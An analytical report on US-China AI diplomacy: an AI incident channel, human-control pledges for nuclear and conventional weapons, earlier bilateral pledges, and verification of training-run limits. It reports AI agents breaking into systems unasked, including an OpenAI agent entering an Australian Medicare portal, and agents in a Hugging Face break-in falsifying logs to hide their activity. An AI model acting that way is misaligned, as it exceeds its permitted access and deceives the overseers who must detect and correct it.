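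Rules do not explain all of the difference, because China and the United States also agreed in 2014 and 2015 on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Officers from both countries reviewed the rules in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Global Times.

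The Soviet agreement probably worked better because both navies sailed worldwide and suffered from each other's harassment, so each gained when the other complied. American planes patrol China's coast far more than Chinese planes patrol America's, so the same kind of agreement benefits the United States more. Washington and Moscow had also made contact routine by testing their hotline every hour and reviewing incidents every year, which made it hard for either to present an ordinary exchange as a favour to the other.

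AI accidents could affect the two countries more evenly than surveillance flights do. Both have companies whose AI agents might break into the other's networks by mistake, and either government would then want the other to believe its explanation. But both countries also break into each other's networks on purpose, so a government that received an honest warning would still have to consider whether a spy agency had disguised an operation as an accident.

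### What an AI incident channel needs

Bessent wants either side to be able to warn the other promptly through the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report. Officials would have to settle at least six things to make that possible.

The two governments would first have to define an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the September summit Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests a lower threshold, which an autonomous agent would meet by gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts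 down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese statistics website and took nothing important, Triolo's definition would require a warning and Chan's would not. The two governments could disagree about whether the American proposal required one.

A low threshold for sending messages would produce more of them and give the staff regular practice, but each message would be an embarrassing admission. Raising the threshold would spare both governments embarrassment, but the line might then go unused until a severe crisis. The governments could reduce the problem by having separate grades of message for routine notices and emergencies.

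The line also needs people at both ends at all hours. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would have to understand a technical report and know which senior official to wake. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The American terminal of the 1963 hotline was in the Pentagon, and Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, recalled that his staff had to extend the connection to the White House when Kosygin's first message arrived in 1967.

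A fixed message format, in English and Chinese, would save time and prevent some misunderstandings. The sender would state what the system did and when, whether it is still active, what it has reached, what has been done to stop it and what help is needed. The form should also have a place for what the sender does not yet know, because officials who must complete every field will wait until their investigation is over, and by then the warning may be useless.

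The recipient must also be able to tell that the message is genuine. For the 1963 hotline, each government prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy, so a message that decoded properly had almost certainly come from the other government. An AI channel would need an equivalent way to verify messages, because software can now imitate an official's voice. The channel should also run on equipment separate from the networks that an incident might affect. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting that VOA cites.

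Authentication shows who sent a message, but the contents may still be false. The sender should include details the recipient can check against its own records, such as the time of an intrusion and the systems it touched. A government that had found several earlier warnings accurate would have more reason to believe the next one.

The most useful rule for replies would treat acknowledging a message and explaining events as separate steps. If Prueher is right about 2001, Chinese officials stayed silent partly because they had not yet agreed on what to say. A duty officer could confirm receipt within minutes without committing Beijing to any account of events, and a fuller answer could follow by a fixed deadline. Brookings suggests only that the two sides might commit to contacting each other between scheduled meetings when something urgent happens.

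Finally, each government needs some assurance about how the other will use the information it shares. A warning may reveal a company's secrets, a flaw in its safeguards or a weakness in widely used software that the recipient could exploit. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such material. Under the U.S. Department of Defense agreement of 1998, the parties keep the details of consultations between themselves and may give outsiders only an agreed summary. An AI channel would probably also need a promise that neither government would use a warning as grounds for sanctions, which would be hard to give after an incident that had hurt people.

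None of this would stop either government from closing the line during a quarrel. The 1998 agreement requires three months' notice to withdraw, but Beijing cancelled the meetings in a day. Scheduled test messages would at least give early warning, because each side would notice when the other stopped replying.

### A breach in Australia, day by day

The best recent test of these requirements involved Australia, not China. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that, according to the government, the agent accessed no personal information. Nobody had asked the agent to break in, and Australia's security agencies did not notice the breach.

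Officially, the breach took place on 18 June, American time, and the company notified the government 84 days later, on 10 September, Australian time. In Australian time the breach took place early on 19 June, so the gap was 83 days. The table uses Australian dates, mainly from documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
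|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness that the agent had used | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
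| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

A channel with a named contact, a standard form and a rule for alerting senior officials could have saved much of the last part of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The agency had a cyber operations centre that worked around the clock, but almost 36 hours passed before staff found the message in a daily check of the inbox. The news took about another week to reach the prime minister's office. According to AP, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

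The prime minister's office found out 92 days after the breach, and OpenAI told no one in the Australian government for the first 83. The company apparently did not know about the breach for all or nearly all of the first 54 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of earlier training incidents. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling the government. Even a perfect hotline between Washington and Canberra would have been useless during those 83 days unless OpenAI had told the US government.

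With China, the same delay could do more damage. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and Chinese investigators had discovered the intrusion in July, Beijing might have used the incident channel to ask whether the United States was responsible. American officials would have checked with their agencies, found nothing and truthfully said they knew of no such operation. In September they would have had to admit that an American company's agent had done it. Chinese officials could reasonably have taken the earlier answer for a lie, and they would have trusted the channel less the next time.

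Triolo therefore told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on when to notify each other. OpenAI now accepts part of this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times, he promised immediate notice of future breaches and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

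The details of a reporting rule would matter a great deal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state. If Australia had been entitled to a report on that timetable, it would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 24-hour deadline would have brought the report four weeks earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't require a company to look for incidents. The California law also defines critical incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered the Medicare breach.

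Companies may also hesitate to report if they expect punishment. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, which is a reasonable question about an intrusion into government systems. A reporting law could keep the penalty for the intrusion and add a heavier one for concealing it, so that companies would do better to report.

Since November 2025, China has required many network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within hours. But the rules mainly concern incidents on the operators' own networks, so they might not cover a Chinese AI agent that broke into a foreign website. China also relies on open-source models, and a developer cannot report what a downloaded copy does on someone else's computers. Beijing would have to require reports from the businesses that run the models as well as those that build them.

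## What a promise of human control requires

The presidents' two pledges of human control forbid almost nothing that either country has said it plans to do. The 2024 Lima pledge rules out letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own. The 2026 pledge, which Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit, also covers conventional war, but he worded it differently each time. Under the narrowest wording, one human order at the start of an operation would satisfy it.

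### The two pledges, clause by clause

| Clause | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Accounts by both governments | Bessent's interview with CNBC |
| What the leaders did | "affirmed the need" | "agreed" |
| The human's role | "control" | "involved", with SI not "autonomous" |
| What it covers | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "any military decisions that SI makes", "major military actions", or the launch of a "major military operation" |
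| Mention of AI | None | "SI" |

The Lima pledge is narrower and clearer. It addresses a real danger. In the 1980s, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation, but they chose one called Perimeter, which left the last step to officers in a bunker. The Lima pledge would forbid the fully automatic system but would probably allow Perimeter, because a person would still decide.

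The hardest word to interpret in the Lima sentence is "control", which both governments use loosely elsewhere. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China wrote that a highly autonomous weapon could still be under human control if people could suspend it at any time and it complied with the laws of war. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, defines the related term "controllability" as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Someone who watches a machine and can switch it off would arguably meet both standards.

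The word "involved" requires even less. A general who orders an attack is involved in it, and so is the technician who loads the target data. Bessent's phrase "any military decisions that SI makes", which The Straits Times quotes in full, makes the problem worse, because if the machine makes the decision, the human must be doing something less than deciding.

It is also unclear what counts as one "decision". An attack involves choices about whether to fight, what to hit, when to fire and when to break off. Before a president gives a nuclear order, other people, and increasingly software, select which warnings and options reach him. The Lima sentence covers the order but does not clearly cover the earlier choices.

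"Major" could refer to the size of an operation or to its consequences. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. The strike used very little force, but Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. Neither government has explained whether an operation like that would count as major.

### Deciding, approving and stopping

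A commander who weighs the evidence and alternatives herself and then gives an order is deciding. If a machine recommends an action and waits for her consent, she is approving. Her role is weaker if she can only stop a machine that will otherwise act. If she is distracted or cut off, a machine that needs her approval will not attack, but a machine that she can only stop will go ahead with the attack.

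American military terms partly blur these roles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon with a "human in the loop" engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a "human on the loop", the operator can monitor the weapon and halt it. A weapon with a "human out of the loop" selects and attacks targets without further intervention. An operator can select a target by finding it herself or by accepting it from a machine's list, so "in the loop" covers both deciding and approving.

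A commander's approval can become a formality when time is short, because checking a software recommendation requires time and some evidence that did not come from the same software. A system that is usually right also gives her little practice at catching its mistakes. And wrongly rejecting a warning may get people on her own side killed, whereas she can defend wrongly accepting one by saying that she followed procedure.

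In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the soldiers' training had not prepared them to identify false alarms. A Pentagon advisory panel later noted that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software. The soldiers made the decision to fire, but they had little basis for overruling the computer.

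Commanders' approval of a machine's advice is worth more if they have enough time, an independent source of information and permission to say no. They should not ignore the advice, which may well be better than their own first impression. An armed force could test its officers in exercises by adding false targets to the machine's list and counting how many they reject. Neither pledge requires such tests or any of these three conditions.

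### Four cases

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. The four cases here range from nuclear warning to cyber operations. They are hypothetical, but armed forces already have or want systems of each kind.

#### Missile-warning data

Neither pledge forbids software that sorts the signals from satellites and radars, discards what it classifies as noise and shows a commander only what looks like a real attack. The president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which satisfies the Lima sentence. Discarding a signal is arguably a military decision that AI makes, but the commander who reads the results is "involved" in it.

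The software could still determine the outcome. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Good filtering software might have removed the error before it reached Petrov, but bad software might have labeled the launches as confirmed and given him less reason to doubt them.

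The Seoul text that China declined to sign addressed this case more directly, because it also covered actions critical to "informing" nuclear decisions. It would require a person to be responsible for what the software leaves out, though it would not ban the software.

#### Targeting software

If a program offers one officer 300 targets an hour, she has 12 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work would have two minutes per target, which might be enough to look at a second image but not to investigate a doubtful target. Neither pledge forbids this arrangement. The Lima sentence does not apply to conventional weapons, and an officer who approves each strike is involved even under Bessent's broadest wording.

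The American armed forces are considering systems that would give people a smaller role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but "critical" is as poorly defined as Bessent's "major".

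More automation could also prevent some mistakes. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might check a proposed target against public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A flag would help the officer with 12 seconds if she had time to act on it.

#### A drone swarm

A commander might give one order to a swarm of drones, which then find targets, divide them up and attack them on their own. The Lima sentence again doesn't apply unless the drones carry nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording matters most in this case. If people must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, somebody has to help choose the targets, so an unsupervised swarm would break the rule. If no "major military operation" may be launched without a human, the commander's order is enough to comply. If AI may not be "autonomous for major military actions", whether the swarm is allowed depends on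 whether the attack is major.

American policy is already more precise than any of these versions. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further instructions. This matters for a swarm because civilians may enter the area after the commander gives the order.

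#### An automated cyber operation

An AI agent might break into an enemy's networks, look for weaknesses and spread faster than anyone could follow. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would permit this even if the agent entered the enemy's nuclear command system. The enemy might still fear that it was losing the ability to retaliate.

Bessent's broadest wording would require human involvement if the operation was military. His narrower versions would apply only if it was also major, and none of them clearly covers a civilian spy agency. Human involvement at the start may not limit the damage. Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine in 2017, and within hours it disrupted companies around the world. People ordered that operation, so it would have met the narrow version of the Shenzhen rule.

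### What each country had already declared

In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised more than the Lima sentence did. It said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In October 2024, three weeks before Lima, the Biden administration forbade national security agencies to use AI to remove that human, in a framework issued alongside Biden's national security memorandum on AI. That December, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

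Trump has since withdrawn part of this. His June 2026 memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25) "and associated guidance". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, identifies NSM-25 as Biden's memorandum of October 2024. As written, the rescission also cancels the framework's ban, and the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may restore the ban. The policy Congress adopted remains in effect.

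Before the Lima statement, China had said much less than the United States about human control of nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first. That policy limits when China would use them but doesn't specify whether a human or a machine would decide. The American radio station WUTC (2024) reported that China had never before made a statement like the one in Lima.

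Neither country's policy prevents it from building autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to some news reports, the United States does not prohibit them. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, and the directive does not require manual control of the weapon. Senior officials must approve covered systems before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities.

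Trump's June memorandum also required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts in early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The update could tighten or loosen the rules, so nobody outside the government can yet compare the Shenzhen pledge with current American policy.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how sensitive the subject is. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company wanted its contract to guarantee that the armed forces would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful. A few months later, Bessent announced a somewhat similar limit as an achievement of the president's trip. These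 positions are compatible if the administration objected mainly to a company setting the limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* treats who has the authority to set it as an open question.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organising to use far more autonomous weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command include testing these systems in exercises and, where possible, in combat. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable dated 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview. It calls for the Pentagon to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October.

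The mission statement that Vincent quotes from the timetable is about building cheap unmanned forces quickly and does not mention human approval. Detailed rules on firing are more likely to appear in the guidance due to go to the armed forces by 4 December than in a short planning document. The command also needs authorisation from Congress, which could attach conditions, though according to the memo the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation.

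China's position sounds stricter, but it defines the weapons very narrowly. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It listed several features of such weapons, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they would kill indiscriminately. A Chinese swarm that an operator could recall would not fit that description. By China's own standard, it could also be under "human control", the phrase Xi used in Shenzhen.

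The two countries' records on international texts about military AI and autonomous weapons also differ, and the American position has changed.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration, November 2023 | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted in favour | Abstained |
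| Seoul text, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Congressional Research Service counted 58 states supporting the American declaration by late November 2024. None of these texts is binding, but they show that China was already reluctant to sign other countries' documents before the Shenzhen summit, and that the United States no longer reliably supports them.

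### Whether the pledges changed anything

Critics can fairly object that both pledges describe what the two countries were already doing. There is no evidence that either country planned to give up human control of nuclear decisions. The Shenzhen rule, at least in its narrow form, allows the swarms and targeting software that both armed forces want. Neither government has announced cancelling or redesigning a weapon because of either pledge.

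Defenders reply that a government finds it harder to abandon a practice after promising a rival to keep it. It could quietly drop a policy of its own, but after a joint statement the other side can protest, and other nuclear powers can ask why they should behave better. Sullivan added at his Lima briefing, according to the White House transcript, that it was a long-term risk for two nuclear powers to be unable to agree on anything in this area.

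This reply works only if others can recognise a breach and are willing to complain about it. Under the Lima sentence, they could recognise one in the extreme case of a machine that launches by itself, if they found out about it. The sentence doesn't help much with warning software, because each government could insist that its leader still decides.

The June 2026 memorandum was a modest test of the reply, and the result was discouraging. A year and a half after Lima, Washington rescinded its own written ban without publicly reaffirming the principle behind it. The joint statement had not created enough pressure to make Washington explain that step. But Trump was replacing a whole Biden policy and may not have been thinking about nuclear weapons. He has not disowned the Lima sentence, and nothing suggests that the president's role in nuclear decisions has changed.

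The reply is even weaker for Shenzhen, because Beijing has not publicly accepted the military rule and could depart from it with few consequences. For now, Washington could do more to bind itself by writing the rule into Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence secretary must notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain it, so a later administration would have to give its reasons for dropping the rule.

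## Whether promises without inspection are kept

Neither pledge of human control lets one government check on the other, so both depend on good faith. Earlier promises between the two countries give only moderate grounds for confidence. After Xi and Barack Obama renounced commercial hacking in 2015, recorded intrusions from China stayed low for roughly two years, and then US officials reported that the hacking had resumed. China bought none of the extra US exports it had promised to buy under the 2020 trade deal. After the Woodside summit, it did restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl, though slowly. Inspectors could one day check compliance with a limit on large AI training runs, but most of the tools they would need are not ready. Human control over weapons would be harder to check.

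### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

Obama announced the understanding with Xi on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington. According to Jones Day's *U.S. and China Agree to Collaborate in Addressing Cyber Theft Scourge* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge applied only to theft "with the intent to provide a competitive advantage to companies or commercial sectors". *Xi, Obama take aim at cybertheft* (Wu and Zhang, 2015), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that both presidents had presented the pledge at a joint news conference.

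The wording allowed spying on a foreign ministry or an arms manufacturer for military purposes. A government could also deny that it had "knowingly" supported hackers who worked for it part-time. To prove a breach, an accuser would have to show who broke in, who sent them and which company was meant to benefit.

The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side had responded. Each government could raise complaints at these meetings, but neither had the right to inspect anything.

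Washington had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year before the deal. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against any foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on hackers who seriously harmed American security or the economy. Newspapers reported before the visit that his administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals, and on 16 September he described the theft as "an act of aggression that has to stop". *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015) reported that after the deal he was still prepared to punish hackers who carried on.

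The best public evidence of what happened next comes from the American security company FireEye. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. The company counted a compromise when a group remotely entered a victim's network. Its data came from its investigations for clients, its monitoring service and its threat-detection products. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it identified 262 compromises, 182 of them in American organisations' networks.

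Monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In the same week, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye's analysts therefore treated the agreement as one event among several. They gave more weight to American pressure and to the publicity that began in 2013, when the company traced years of theft to a unit of the Chinese army. They also pointed to Xi's efforts to bring military hackers under central command and crack down on officers who used state resources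 for private ends.

Fortune (2016) raised the possibility that Chinese hackers had simply become better at hiding. FireEye's evidence is mixed. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one in late 2014, while another changed nothing for two years. The last months of the count are also the least reliable. FireEye estimated that the typical intrusion discovered in 2015 had gone unnoticed for about five months, so some break-ins from May 2016 were probably still unknown when its analysts published in June.

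The count also includes spying on governments and armed forces, which the pledge did not cover. FireEye's Laura Galante told Fortune that it was difficult to know whether intruders worked for the state and whether their motives were economic. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, one group entered an American technology company's network and collected data on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. Investigators who observed a break-in therefore could not always tell whether it broke the pledge.

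American findings became less favourable during 2018. In February the US intelligence agencies still judged Chinese hacking to be well below its level before the pledge. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, and the US trade representative reported that state-backed theft was continuing. In December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies and other targets. Prosecutors said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and a senior Justice Department official called the thefts a violation of the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the accusations. The United States made them during a trade war, but prosecutors supported them with names, dates and methods.

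American pressure probably changed Chinese behaviour before September 2015, and the pledge may then have prolonged the change. The pressure may have weakened once Washington imposed penalties. By late 2018 Trump had put tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so China had less to lose by resuming its earlier behaviour.

### Export targets and fentanyl chemicals

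The trade deal that Trump's first administration signed with China in January 2020 was much easier to check, because anyone could follow China's purchases in published trade statistics. According to *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022), China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of the target, which was $13.6 billion less than if its purchases had stayed at their 2017 level.

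The pandemic was partly to blame, since it stopped most tourism and business travel. Regulators had also grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and the American energy industry had warned that it lacked the capacity to supply what the deal required. But China was behind from the start, and Bown considers the original targets problematic, if not unrealistic. China came closest to its target in farm products, reaching 83 percent. Its pork purchases exceeded expectations, largely because swine fever had created a shortage at home. The agreement allowed Washington to retaliate for missed targets, but the Biden administration imposed no new tariffs over them. The US opened a formal investigation only in October 2025.

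China did more on fentanyl, although the effects are harder to measure. It had suspended counter-narcotics cooperation after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. At Woodside Xi agreed to resume it, and Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. A joint working group met in January 2024. That September China imposed controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl, two and a half years after a United Nations commission voted to control them worldwide. It added controls on two more in July 2025. By then Trump had imposed a 20 percent tariff over fentanyl. He halved it after the Busan summit, and China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America.

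American overdose deaths fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024, according to provisional federal estimates. How much China contributed is uncertain, because deaths had begun to fall before most of the Chinese controls took effect, and wider use of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, also saved lives. Traffickers can switch to chemicals that nobody has listed yet, as they turned to fentanyl's ingredients after China banned every form of the finished drug in 2019. American officials can read China's list of controlled chemicals, but they cannot see how strictly local police enforce it.

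| Promise | Could outsiders measure the result? | Penalty | China's own interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly, through private security companies | Sanctions, threatened beforehand | Firmer control over military hackers | Fewer intrusions, then renewed theft by US accounts |
| Buy an extra $200 billion of exports, 2020 | Yes, from trade statistics | Retaliation allowed, but not used by Biden | Weak, except for goods in short supply | None of the extra bought |
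| Act against fentanyl chemicals, 2023 | The rules, but hardly their enforcement | Tariffs from 2025 | Better relations and tariff relief | Controls adopted, some of them late |

Of the three cases, the trade deal had the clearest measure of compliance but the worst result, so measurement alone is not enough. China did more when Washington seemed ready to impose a penalty, or when the promised step also suited Beijing. Xi already wanted firmer control of his army's hackers, and China's chemical industry is large enough that restricting a few products does it little harm. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since the penalties coincided with other changes.

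A government still needs evidence of a breach before it can justify a penalty. In the hacking case, private companies supplied some because the victims were their clients. If a data centre in either country broke a limit on AI, nobody outside that country would have a similar reason to be inside it, so the two governments would have to arrange to get the evidence themselves.

### Checking a limit on training runs

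No US-China summit has produced a limit on how large an AI system either country may train. Researchers have studied such a limit closely because training a frontier model takes months and thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verifiers must confirm both that declared computing is what its operator claims and that nobody is doing undeclared computing on a large scale.

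Suppose the two governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training if it runs at 40 percent of its rated speed. A run at the limit would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is 29 days on 10,000 chips or nine and a half months on 1,000.

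#### Chip records

Verifiers would begin by finding the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies supply their high-speed memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that having so few suppliers makes it feasible to follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

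Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller companies that investigators could identify with more work, but on the order of a million might stay unaccounted for. Under the limit described above, a hidden site would need about one percent of those unaccounted-for chips to finish a banned run in a month.

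A sales record also does not show where a chip is now. A chip could help prove its location by answering signals from several dozen servers around the world. Its reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server that sent the signal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers a software version achievable in the near term. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a government that extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from somewhere else. Chip records will also become less complete if China succeeds in building its own supply chain.

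#### Data-centre inspection

Inspectors would next visit the declared data centres, compare the chips with the records and install cameras to show that no chips leave. This requires no new technology. However, inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them, so the operator would log every job and verifiers would rerun a sample to check the log's accuracy. If the logged jobs accounted for nearly all the chip-hours, too few would remain for a banned run.

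A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can account for 96 percent of them, the remaining 288,000 are far fewer than the 6.9 million that a banned training run needs. But two dozen such sites could reach that total in a month by pooling their unexplained hours, and one site could reach it in two years. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government that wanted to cheat would spread its training over many places, which might force verifiers to monitor even fairly small sites.

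Rerunning jobs would also expose the models and data that companies most want to protect. Verifiers would need a computing centre that both countries trusted to keep those secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's data traffic for later checks. The device is still a schematic design and would not find undeclared sites.

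Without access to anyone's code, verifiers could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists such limits among its possible methods. But new training techniques are making these limits less effective. Ansari cites the INTELLECT-1 project, whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

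#### Power use

Electricity use could help reveal undeclared sites. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need cooling equipment that looks unusual for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a government tried to hide a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection.

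Utility records have a similar weakness. They would show a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals can also draw that much power steadily.

At a declared site, power readings might show what kind of work the chips are doing, because training draws current in a different pattern from answering users' questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. The method records the pattern of permitted work and flags departures from it. It caught almost all the hidden training in the tests, including training disguised in five ways. But it could fail without warning if the operator secretly ran some training while the verifier was recording the permitted pattern. Kimpson did not test the method against an operator who adapts to it, and nobody yet knows how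 well it would work across thousands of chips.

#### What is ready

The table relies mainly on Ansari's ratings, and on Baker and colleagues for the methods that depend on people.

| Method | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared sites | What the chips are computing, and undeclared sites | Usable now |
| Satellite images | Most small sites and some hidden large ones | Usable now for large sites |
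| Utility records | Whether a heavy load is AI | Usable now as a rough guide |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Violations by loyal or frightened staff | Usable now, with unknown reliability |
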